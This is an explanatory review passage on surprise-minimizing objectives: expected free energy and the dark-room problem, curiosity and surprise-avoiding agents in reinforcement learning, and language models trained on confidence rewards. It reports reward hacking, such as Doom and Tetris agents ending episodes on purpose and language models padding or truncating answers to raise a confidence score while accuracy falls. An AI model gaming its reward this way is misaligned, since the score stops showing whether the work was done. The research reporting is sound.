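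The paper also claims that an agent minimizing the free energy of the future will pursue its goals while exploring as little as possible, because it minimizes the sum of two terms. The first measures how well the observations fit the biased model, given the hidden state, and the second is the information gain. The lamp suggests a weaker conclusion, because the two terms do not vary independently. With the lamp connected to the switch, they are 0.51 and 0.69 nats. If the lamp's color were random and unrelated to the switch, they would be 1.20 and 0. The total is 1.20 both times, which is the average surprisal of the colors against the agent's preferences. The paper's appendix shows that the free energy of the future always reduces to this average when the agent's inference is exact. Learning therefore neither raises nor lowers the total in this example, and the agent stays in the dark because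 the total is lower there.

The free energy of the future is never below the surprisal, but expected free energy, with exact inference, is below it by the information gain. In the lit room, the expected free energy is 0.51 and the surprisal is 1.20. An agent that lowers its score by learning more therefore moves the score further from the surprisal it was supposed to track. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) had stated that, for systems at a steady state, expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprisal of a future state. According to Millidge and colleagues, this is true only when the agent's inference is so poor that the error in its beliefs exceeds the information gain.

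They tried to repair the derivation and could not. The formula for $G$ follows if the agent's belief after the observation is assumed to be the same as its prediction before it, but then the information gain is zero. They do not object to expected free energy as a practical objective, and they leave open whether it can be justified in continuous time, where the theory began.

### Wanting variety and wanting to know

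Schwartenbeck and colleagues had already separated two questions that the dark room tends to run together. One is why an agent that minimizes surprise does not seek out an empty environment, which they answered with prior expectations. The other is why such an agent would actively explore. Their answer to that was not information gain about hidden states. They proposed that the agent chooses the course of action that minimizes the KL divergence between likely outcomes and desired ones. By the identity for cross-entropy,

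$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(o\mid u)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid u)}\big[-\ln\tilde p(o)\big] - H\big(q(o\mid u)\big),$$

so the agent wants outcomes that it prefers and also wants them to vary. The balance depends on how much the outcomes differ in value. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that this is why people care more about variety when they buy a chocolate bar than when they buy a car.

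But minimizing this divergence differs from minimizing surprise, because average surprisal is only the first term on the right. In *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) distinguish two kinds of objective. An agent with an "evidence objective" maximizes the average log probability of its observations under its preferences, which minimizes their average surprisal. An agent with a "divergence objective" tries to match the whole distribution of its observations to the preferred one. In a simulation, they gave both objectives a preferred distribution with two humps. The evidence objective put nearly all the probability in a narrow spike at the highest point, while the divergence objective reproduced both humps. Exploration comes from the entropy term, which only the divergence objective has. Part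 of the entropy of the observations is information about hidden states, so an agent that seeks varied observations will often learn about those states too.

However, valuing information doesn't necessarily get the agent out of the room. The table gives the lit room's score in three situations, with the same preferences as before. The agent leaves the dark room if that score is below 0.92.

| Situation | Average surprisal against preferences | Expected free energy | Divergence from preferred outcomes |
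|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Lit room, lamp shows an unknown switch | 1.20 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Lit room, lamp shows a switch the agent already knows | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Lit room, lamp changes color at random | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.51 |

An agent that minimizes average surprisal never leaves the room. One that minimizes expected free energy leaves when it can learn something about the switch. One that minimizes the divergence also leaves to watch a lamp that can teach it nothing, and it keeps watching indefinitely. In 2020, Millidge and colleagues proposed replacing expected free energy with the divergence between the agent's predicted and desired futures. This becomes ordinary free energy once the agent has made its observation, so the agent can perceive and plan with one objective. But it adds a reward for unpredictable observations, and in this example it gives the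 same scores as the last column.

### Later derivations

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) continued the search for a derivation in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, which examines four formulas that the literature treats as the same quantity. The information-gain formula follows from the divergence between predicted and preferred observations plus ambiguity, the uncertainty about what the agent will observe that would remain even if it knew the hidden state. But nobody has yet rigorously justified this starting point. Starting from the divergence between predicted and preferred hidden states has been justified, but the information-gain formula does not follow from it.

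The two starting points can even conflict. In one of their examples, each of two observations matches its hidden state 60% of the time, and the agent wants to see the first observation 80% of the time. No mixture of the two states can produce that, because solving for one gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. Champion and colleagues say that researchers now recognize variational and expected free energy as very different, citing recent work by Friston among other sources. But *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) still presents expected free energy as the variational free energy that an agent expects to incur.

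*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) starts instead from physics and treats expected free energy as a nearly universal rule for which paths a system will take. Champion and colleagues explain that its link between expected and ordinary free energy holds for systems with almost no random fluctuations. In such systems, observations reveal hidden states almost perfectly, so ambiguity vanishes and the last two columns of the table would always agree. Modelers keep the ambiguity term anyway so that their agents look for unambiguous situations. In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) adds that the derivation assumes future actions and observations have matching entropy, and that whether real environments satisfy this is still an open question.

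Nuijten and colleagues derive expected free energy, plus a cost for changing beliefs, from ordinary free-energy minimization. They multiply the generative model by the agent's preferences and by three factors they call epistemic priors. These make a plan more probable if it keeps many states open, a state more probable if it gives clear observations, and an observation more probable if the agent can learn about the model's parameters from it. They tested this in environments including a T-shaped maze, where the reward is in one of two arms and a cue elsewhere shows which. The priors made the agent seek information, and Nuijten and colleagues describe them as necessary and sufficient for this. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) compares three objectives and reports that the two without such priors give the agent no drive to seek information, although with one of them the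 agent still pursues its goals correctly.

This unifies perception and planning under one procedure. It also shows that the agent is curious because someone wrote curiosity into the model. The priors are unusual because the agent computes them from its current beliefs instead of holding them before the evidence came in. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) also makes this step explicit, stating that planning emerges when one places priors over paths so that they minimize expected free energy.

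### Knowledge that pays for itself

Seth and colleagues' argument is still partly right. Suppose that the switch also decides which of two cupboards holds food, and that for the next step the agent's preferences assign probability 0.9 to finding food and 0.1 to an empty cupboard. If the agent guesses, its average surprisal at that step is 1.20 nats. If it has seen the lamp, it opens the right cupboard, and the surprisal is 0.11. Looking adds 0.29 nats now and saves 1.10 later, so an agent that counts only surprise against its preferences will look, even without an information term.

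For this to work, the agent has to take into account that it will know more by the time it chooses a cupboard. A planner that compares only fixed sequences of actions cannot do that, because "look at the lamp, then open the left cupboard" succeeds exactly as often as opening the left cupboard without looking. Wei shows that the standard expected-free-energy agent has this limitation, and that its information term partly compensates for it. Wei compares the agent with an ideal reward maximizer, which foresees how its beliefs will change and so already explores whenever that will increase its reward. Wei proves an upper bound on how far the agent can fall short of this ideal, and the bound is lower with the information term than without it. The proof assumes that every step brings at least 2 nats of information, which is more than it takes to identify one of seven equally likely states. A lower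 upper bound also does not by itself mean that the actual shortfall is smaller.

The information term can also do harm. A newer "sophisticated" version of expected free energy accounts for future changes in belief but keeps the term, so the agent values information twice, once for its usefulness and once for its own sake. Wei warns that such an agent may neglect its task to gather information unless its preferences are strong enough. The designer chooses how strong they are. In the original lamp example, multiplying the agent's log preferences by three raises the extra penalty for the lit room from 0.29 to 0.86 nats. This exceeds the lamp's value, so the agent stays in the dark even though it still ranks the outcomes in the same order.

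Minimizing surprise therefore produces curiosity only as a means to an end. The agent needs fixed preferences, a horizon long enough to use what it learns, and a world in which that knowledge affects what it will observe. Without fixed preferences, a long horizon can have the opposite effect, as it did for the agent that got used to the dark. Curiosity about a switch that controls only a lamp must be added as a separate assumption, whether as a subtracted term, a divergence in place of a surprisal, or a prior. This may well be a good assumption for a designer to make, but it gets the agent out of the room only while there is something left to learn.

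## What do simulated agents do when they are rewarded for low surprise?

Thornton predicted that an agent whose model only records what it has seen would find the dullest place it could and never move again. Berseth and colleagues built agents close to this case, yet several learned to play video games well. Later researchers found, however, that the same kind of agent stands still in a quiet maze.

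### How the agent works

The method, SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), trains an agent over many episodes. Each episode begins with a record that contains only the first state. At every step:

1. The policy chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state.
2. The agent's reward is the log probability of that state under a model fitted to the record so far.
3. The agent adds the new state to the record and refits the model.

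A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then improves the policy, and the next episode begins with a fresh record.

The models are mostly simple. The Tetris board is 4 squares by 10, and for each square the model stores the fraction of past steps in which it was filled. If a square was filled in nine of the ten steps so far, the surprisal is 0.11 nats if it is filled again and 2.30 nats if it is empty.

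In another episode the same square might have been empty nine times out of ten, and the two numbers would be swapped. An agent that saw only the board would therefore get different rewards for the same board for reasons it couldn't see, which standard algorithms assume does not happen. Berseth and colleagues solve this problem by giving the policy the model's parameters and the step count as well as the board. Together with the next board, these determine the next reward and parameters, so the rules no longer seem to change during the episode.

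The extra inputs also let the agent plan for its own adaptation. It can enter unfamiliar states now because they will become familiar later. For example, a robot might build a shelter to escape changeable weather. In the two-room example, the same kind of foresight gave the agent a reason to stay in the dark.

### Environments that do not keep still

Berseth and colleagues mostly chose environments that get worse if the agent does nothing useful. In Tetris, pieces keep arriving. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs. Depending on the task, a simulated humanoid slides toward a cliff, rides a platform that moves backwards, or stands on a pedestal while objects hit it.

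The agents received no task reward. After 3,000 epochs of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly and matched an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. The Doom agents learned to dodge fireballs, and the humanoid braced itself at the edge of the cliff. Agents that sought novelty did worse as training went on. In Tetris they made more and more distinct patterns of blocks, and the novelty-seeking humanoid jumped off the cliff.

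An agent needs skill to keep surprise low in these environments because doing nothing leads to unfamiliar states. In Tetris, the board fills up with new patterns unless the player clears rows, which repeatedly returns it to a nearly empty state. In a maze where nothing else moves, an agent that stands still sees the same picture at every step. A model fitted to those pictures assigns the next one a probability of 1, so the agent already gets the maximum reward, which is zero. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that in static environments their method "may trivially find low entropy policies".

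They also tried to measure how disruptive an environment is. They took the entropy of the states visited by a surprise-minimizing agent and by a novelty-seeking agent, subtracted the entropy for a randomly acting agent from each, and added the two differences. A clearly negative sum indicates an unstable environment.

| Game | Novelty-seeking agent minus random | Surprise-minimizing agent minus random | Sum |
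|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (*DefendTheLine*) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | +5.8 | +0.3 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

In Tetris, acting at random produces almost as much entropy as seeking it, so only the agent that minimizes entropy has to learn. In Berzerk, random play produces almost as little entropy as minimizing it, so only the agent that seeks entropy has to learn. Comparing agents with a random one in this way is a rough measure, because the entropy scale depends on the game's images and on the model, and in River Raid the minimizer ended up with more entropy than the random agent. Still, the comparison gave Berseth and colleagues a reason to expect poor results on most Atari games before they had tried them all.

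### Dying as a dark room

Agents found something like a dark room even in the unstable environments. The Doom agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because that returned them to a familiar starting state. The Tetris agents quickly stacked their pieces in a single tower and lost. To prevent this, Berseth and colleagues made the Doom agents invulnerable during training. In Tetris they cleared the board after a loss but let the episode and its record continue, so the agent could no longer end the episode by losing. The skilled play therefore depended on these changes as well as on the reward. This concern applies less to the humanoid results, since agents on the cliff and the pedestal also learned to fall less often when episodes had a fixed length.

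Another environment tests whether minimizing surprise can lead an agent to seek information. Enemies chase the agent through a haunted house, and it can reach a safe room only through doors that change position between episodes. The trained agent looks for the doors, accepting more surprise early on for much less later. Its curiosity is a means to an end, as in the example of the lamp and the cupboards. But the agent discovered the safe room only when training included a bonus for visiting locations it had rarely been to, which shows that an agent trained on the surprise reward alone can miss the plan that earns the most reward.

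Berseth and colleagues could also choose what the agent expected by putting states into the record before the episode began. When the record started with a checkerboard pattern, the Tetris agent built one. When they combined the surprise reward with a reward for walking, including eight recorded walks in the initial record made the humanoid learn faster and fall less. These are prior expectations like those Friston appealed to, although here new experience can outweigh them. Others have also added the surprise reward to a task reward. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), giving the surprise reward a weight of about 0.12 made simulated energy use steadier.

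### The noisy television

Reversing the sign of the reward gives an agent that seeks surprise. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested such agents in 54 environments. Their reward was the error in predicting the next observation from the current observation and action. With one way of encoding the images, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although the score was not part of their reward. They also tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. The surprise-minimizing agents in Doom had been drawn to the same kind of restart.

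The weakness follows from the cross-entropy identity. Learning removes the KL divergence but leaves the entropy, so an agent rewarded for surprise keeps seeking the most random outcomes it can find, even with a perfect model. The usual example is a television showing static, which the agent can watch forever without ever being able to predict it.

Burda and colleagues had not seen this in their games, so they built a test. In a maze of nine rooms, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs.

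Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) proposed a way around the problem in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. Their agent, RND, uses an image to predict the output of a second neural network whose random weights never change. The image fully determines that output, so the prediction error should be high only for images unlike those the agent has seen. The agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards.

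But a screen that keeps showing new images stays unfamiliar, so RND keeps rewarding the agent for watching it. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) treat RND as maximizing the entropy of observations. They show that, under that assumption, an agent free to divide its time among states would spend time in each state in proportion to $e^{h}$, where $h$ is the entropy of what it sees there. Suppose one of nine rooms has a television that shows 100 equally likely pictures, and each of the other eight never changes. The agent would spend 100/108 of its time, or 93%, with the television.

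The attraction to noise was weaker in later experiments. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent two to four times as long in a noisy room as an agent trained to reach goals, but its success rate fell by 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-trained agent.

Another remedy is to reward the agent for improvement in its model's predictions, since predictions of random noise cannot improve. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tested this in a task where the agent drives a car in a valley and one action replaces its view with random numbers. Adding that action reduced the share of the state space the agent covered from 77% to 67%. RND's coverage fell from 46% to 28%. Coverage fell from 91% to 13% for curiosity restricted to features that help identify the agent's own action, possibly because noise that the agent triggers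 does help identify its action. A method based on disagreement among several models fell from 91% to 61%, which is hard to distinguish from the first agent's 67% with five runs each. Researchers still treat the problem as open, and *CIG* (2026) includes several new tests with noise that the agent can trigger. Wang, whose language-model agents come up later, calls the noisy television and the dark room "the same failure reached from opposite directions".

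### Choosing which way to go

An agent might use both rewards if each fails where the other works. Fickinger and colleagues let two policies take turns controlling one body. The first is trained to put the second into surprising situations, and the second is trained to get back to predictable ones. In one example, the second policy learned to lock the door to a room full of randomly moving objects. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) trains one component to maximize surprise and another to minimize it, because the entropy of an environment may not be known in advance.

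*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent choose whether to seek or avoid surprise in each episode. The baseline is the entropy of the states a random agent visits. After each episode, the agent's choice gets a score equal to the percentage by which its entropy differs from that baseline, up or down. If the baseline is 10, an episode of seeking surprise that ends at 14 scores 40%, and an episode of avoiding it that ends at 9 scores 10%. The agent then mostly picks the option with the higher average score and occasionally tries the other.

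The adaptive agent was compared with one agent that always minimized surprise and another that always maximized it. In a static maze, the minimizer stood still and the maximizer found the goal. On a map with randomly moving butterflies, the minimizer caught them, which removed the source of surprise, and the maximizer left them alone. The adaptive agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and to avoid it in Tetris and on a large butterfly map, where it caught more than half of the butterflies.

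On a small map, however, it learned to seek surprise and avoid the butterflies. A random agent there catches most of them anyway, so catching them changes the entropy no more than avoiding them does. It made the same mistake on large, crowded maps. The score measures how much the agent can change the entropy, which may not be what anyone wants it to do. In simplified versions of Space Invaders and Seaquest, an agent trained on the game score had about the same entropy as a random one, so neither seeking nor avoiding surprise was a good guide to playing well.

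### A reward with no direction to choose

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, published in July, try to get both behaviors from a single reward. It takes from expected free energy the term for learning the model's parameters $\theta$, drops preferences, and adds a penalty for randomness:

$$U(s,a) = I(\theta; S' \mid s,a,D) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(S' \mid s,a,\theta)\big].$$

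The first term is what the agent expects to learn about the rules of its world from the next state $S'$, given its data $D$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the uncertainty about $S'$ that would remain if the agent knew those rules. The agent should explore where it can still learn something and otherwise prefer predictable outcomes. It would avoid a television showing static, because it would learn nothing from the static and be penalized for its unpredictability.

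The tests used small versions of the two environments from Hugessen and colleagues, with 15 runs per method. Each butterfly episode had six butterflies and lasted 100 steps. The maze column gives the highest success rate over any 20 consecutive episodes.

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement among models | 1.72 | 1.00 |
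| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| The new reward | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 0.93 |

SMiRL failed in the maze, as expected, and with the butterflies it did only slightly better than going to the center and waiting, which catches 2.45 butterflies. The new reward worked in both environments, but so did RND, which has no mechanism for switching between seeking and avoiding surprise. Furutanpey and Dustdar did not compare their agent with earlier methods that switch. The butterflies also disappear as the agent catches them, so the experiments did not test it with lasting noise.

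The implementation is also further from the theory than the formula suggests. The intended estimate of information gain shrank to almost nothing, so exploration was driven instead by a count of how often the agent had encountered each combination of its position, its action and the number of butterflies left. Every catch created combinations the agent had not tried, and Furutanpey and Dustdar report that this was the main source of novelty. The agent was curious about catching butterflies partly because its designers had included the number left in the count.

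By the end of training, success in the maze had dropped to 0.04. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected a decline, because an agent that has learned the maze gets nothing more from exploring it. The agent with the lamp went back to the dark room for the same reason. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest saving the maze agent at its peak for later use on a task.

### When the best policy is the wrong one

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) works out the best possible policies in a simple case. This rules out imperfect training there, which might explain some of the failures above. In this case, a machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine or keep a display running. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display switched off.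 The running display shows random digits and colors according to a rule the agent already knows, but keeping it on means losing the chance to inspect.

With a bonus for rarely seen observations, every optimal policy skips the inspection if the agent plans at least 64 steps ahead. The same is true of two prediction-based rewards and a reward for empowerment (how much influence the agent has over what it will observe) when future rewards count for less than immediate ones. A bonus for rare observations led the agent in the haunted house to the safe room, but here it makes the agent skip the only action that would reveal whether the alarm will ring. A better training algorithm would only make the agent skip it more reliably.

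## What happens to language models that are rewarded for confidence?

Unlike the surprise-minimizing agents in Tetris and Doom, a language model trained for confidence is rewarded based on its own output, without any check on whether its answers are right. In 2025, several research groups found that such rewards could raise scores on mathematics tests about as much as training on correct answers does. When training continued, the scores usually fell again, sometimes below their starting point, while the reward kept rising.

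### Four ways to score confidence

Suppose a model answers a prompt $x$ with $T$ tokens, $y_1,\dots,y_T$. Before writing token $t$, it has a probability distribution $p_t$ over a vocabulary of $V$ possible tokens. One confidence reward is the average entropy of these distributions with the sign reversed:

$$r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t).$$

This reward reaches its maximum of zero when the model is certain of every next token. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it without dividing by $T$. He and colleagues list another method from the same year, RENT, that also uses this reward.

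Agarwal and colleagues also tried the log-probability of the whole answer, which counts only the tokens that the model actually wrote:

$$r_{\text{sequence}} = \ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t(y_t).$$

This reward is the negative of the answer's surprisal under the model that produced it. Extra tokens can only lower the reward, so it favors short answers. Ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, score −1.05 in total, while a hundred score −10.5. Later studies mostly divide by the answer's length, $T$, which can reward padding instead. If an answer has 100 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.3 nats, adding 100 highly predictable tokens at 0.01 nats each raises the score from −0.30 to about −0.16.

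Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, built a method called Intuitor on a third quantity, self-certainty. It measures how far each distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

$$r_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\ln\big(V\,p_t(v)\big).$$

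Since $\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,U) = \ln V - H(p_t)$, the entropy reward is the same divergence with the two distributions swapped, apart from a constant. The swap can change which of two predictions counts as more confident. Here is an example with a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
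| 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |

The first prediction is much more confident by entropy, but the second is much more confident by self-certainty because it gives two tokens almost no probability, even though it is evenly split between the other two.

The majority-vote reward ignores token probabilities. The trainer samples $G$ answers to a question, extracts the final results $a_1,\dots,a_G$, and pays each answer for matching the most common one:

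$$r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common result,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Some methods reward a model's sampled answers for matching the most common one. If five of eight samples end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9, the five earn 1 and the others earn nothing. The best-known of these methods is TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which trains a model on test questions without using their answers. The reward formula doesn't require answers to depend on the question, so a model that answered 7 to everything would earn the full reward every time.

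### Why anyone expected this to work

Training with a confidence reward requires only questions, while a verifiable reward also requires a way to check the answers. Mathematics problems need reference solutions, and programming problems need test suites and somewhere safe to run the code. Zhao and colleagues add that future models may work on problems that people cannot easily judge.

The main assumption behind rewarding a language model for confidence is that its confident answers are more likely to be correct. Agarwal and colleagues limit this claim to reasonably capable models. Majority voting relies on a similar assumption, that different lines of reasoning will reach the right answer more often than any single wrong one. Researchers had long minimized entropy on unlabeled examples while training classifiers on labeled ones, but they had rarely trained a language model only to minimize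 entropy.

Rewarding confidence also reverses a common practice in reinforcement learning, where designers add a bonus for high policy entropy so that the agent keeps trying new actions. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model differs from a simulated robot that learns from scratch. If the model already learned the skills in pretraining, it may do better by committing to fewer lines of reasoning.

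### Scores that rise without labels

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on 35,000 problems. They trained a second model on 25,000 programming problems. The table gives average scores, in percent, on five mathematics tests and two programming tests.

| Training | Uses correct answers or tests? | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
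| Token entropy | No | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| Sequence log-probability | No | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| Agreement among answers | No | 40.7 | – |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |

RLOO is a method similar to GRPO that compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the others. In this experiment, the agreement reward for each answer is the share of samples that match it, which is a softer version of the majority vote. The agreement reward has no entry for programming because two correct programs rarely look the same.

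Rewarding confidence worked about as well as rewarding correctness here, but Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop their reinforcement-learning runs early. If that set had reference answers, as validation sets usually do, the procedure still needed some labels. Because the runs were stopped early, we also don't know what would have happened later in training.

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same model without reinforcement learning. They minimized token entropy directly as a loss for 10 steps on a single problem, such as finding the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 53.0% to 78.8%, and the average over six tests of mathematics, logic and programming rose from 29.2% to 51.1%.

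These figures are probably closer to a best case than a typical one. Average scores could differ by a factor of two between random seeds with identical settings, and Gao and colleagues chose a sampling temperature of 0.5 partly because scores varied more there, so the best runs scored higher. The method also needed more than one unlabeled problem, because they looked for problems that the model solved about half the time, and finding those requires correct answers. The Qwen models may also have seen the test problems during pretraining. A later version of the work, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, addresses this with a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data that excludes those problems, and still reports substantial gains.

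Zhao and colleagues replaced the usual reward in GRPO with self-certainty and trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. They compared this method with ordinary GRPO and with a version that treated the most common answer as correct.

| Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy in percent | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) |
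|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| GRPO with the most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, training with majority voting as the reward came within a point of training with correct answers, consistent with TTRL's results from training on test questions. Self-certainty did slightly worse in mathematics but considerably better in programming, although none of the training problems involved programming. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the model had begun to explain its reasoning before writing code. They also trained the model with rewards of 0 or 1 assigned by coin flip, and its performance deteriorated badly, so the gains did not come simply from applying GRPO with any reward.

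A model can also be rewarded for producing samples that agree in meaning, even if their wording differs. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* uses this reward and reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 33.7% to 51.6% on mathematics tests.

### How much of the gain is mathematics?

Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.8% on MATH500 when Agarwal and colleagues tested it and 53.0% when Gao and colleagues did. This nine-point gap suggests that the model's score depends heavily on how researchers prompt it and sample its answers. Some of the improvement from training may therefore come from presenting answers in the expected way.

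Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is an extreme case. Before training, it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and solved 0.2% of the GSM8K problems. After 58 updates with self-certainty as the reward, it solved 71.1%. The model could probably already solve many of the problems and learned to produce a readable solution, since it is unlikely to have learned that much arithmetic in 58 updates from a reward with no information about arithmetic.

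Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined this directly in *No Free Lunch* and reached a similar conclusion. In their experiments, most of the early improvement came from following instructions better, and reasoning improved only a little.

This would explain why the method helps less with models that already follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues found little improvement in such models, and some got worse. They then blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart in different proportions, and trained each blend with self-certainty. Blends closer to the base model started with higher entropy and gained more. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that their one-problem method lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on six tests from 50.3% to 49.8%. The average for a model already trained by reinforcement learning fell from 49.3% to 44.5%. Zhao and colleagues,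 however, report modest gains for an instruction-tuned Llama model.

Confidence is sometimes a poor guide to the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the same way as the Qwen model. Training with correct answers raised its mathematics average from 19.6% to 25.6%, but the two confidence rewards raised it only to 19.9% and 20.5%. They also tested whether a model could read a person's statements and predict that person's attitude to something new. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 65.9% and never got above 66.3%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence reflects broad values absorbed in pretraining, which are little help in predicting one person's attitudes.

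### When training continues

In the one-problem experiment, scores peaked around step 10 and then declined, while the entropy loss kept falling. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with three rewards (token entropy, self-certainty and average log-probability) on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Scores generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, in some cases below those of the untrained model. Some runs broke down abruptly, with enormous gradients and suddenly shorter answers. Only Qwen2.5-Math kept improving for as long as they trained it.

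Zhang and colleagues link the decline to words such as "but" and "wait", which a model often writes when it is about to reconsider. The next token tends to be uncertain at these points, so minimizing entropy makes the words rarer. The model then has fewer chances to catch a mistake.

Zhao and colleagues tested other confidence rewards against their own, self-certainty, and describe some of the failures in an appendix. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for low token entropy, after a few updates it wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. This model already tended to repeat itself, and repetitive text has low entropy, so the reward reinforced the repetition. The larger Qwen2.5-3B avoided this at first. Over two passes through the data, its performance peaked at about the same level with either reward. It then declined steadily with token entropy as its answers grew longer,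 but stayed near the peak with self-certainty.

The log-probability rewards failed in the two ways we might expect from the arithmetic. When the rewards weren't divided by answer length, answers became much shorter and accuracy dropped sharply. When they were, answers became too long and training became unstable.

Self-certainty looks better in these comparisons, but the main runs of Zhao and colleagues lasted only 50 to 117 updates. Their first attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed almost immediately, with the model solving the given problem and then moving on to an unrelated one. They had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and take more samples per problem. They also found that training on incomplete questions can make a model more confident when writing its own problem-like text than when answering.

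### Five rewards on one model

He et al. ran longer and more systematic tests, mostly on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained this model on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, and measured its accuracy on three sets of competition problems, with 32 samples per problem.

They first compared majority voting with correct answers as the source of the reward. Early on, majority voting did as well or slightly better. Later, the model's samples agreed with each other more and more, so the majority-vote reward kept rising. But that reward matched the true one less and less often, and accuracy on the competition problems fell. The model's entropy also dropped faster than with correct answers.

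Poor settings alone are unlikely to explain the collapse. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples per problem for each of five rewards. Some choices greatly affected how long training lasted, but nearly every run eventually got worse. Even when they combined the settings that had helped most, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. A run of 58 or 117 updates could easily end before the collapse.

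The five rewards failed in three ways:

- With self-certainty and majority voting, performance declined gradually, and neither run collapsed within the first pass through the data. He and colleagues suggest that self-certainty pushes less aggressively toward a single token, and that majority voting leaves the wording alone because it looks only at final results.
- When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, meaning the product of its token probabilities, answers became very short.
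- With token entropy and average log-probability, the model padded its answers with repeated text, since predictable repetition improves an average.

The last two patterns agree with the appendix of Zhao and colleagues, although the models were different. Self-certainty ranks above token entropy in both the first pattern and the appendix, but He and colleagues found that it only delays the decline.

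### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

Because a rising average can hide what happens on individual problems, He and colleagues picked 25 problems at random from MATH500 and trained a separate copy of the model on each, for 100 epochs with eight samples at a time. The reward was the average log-probability. They tracked each copy's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most probable next token.

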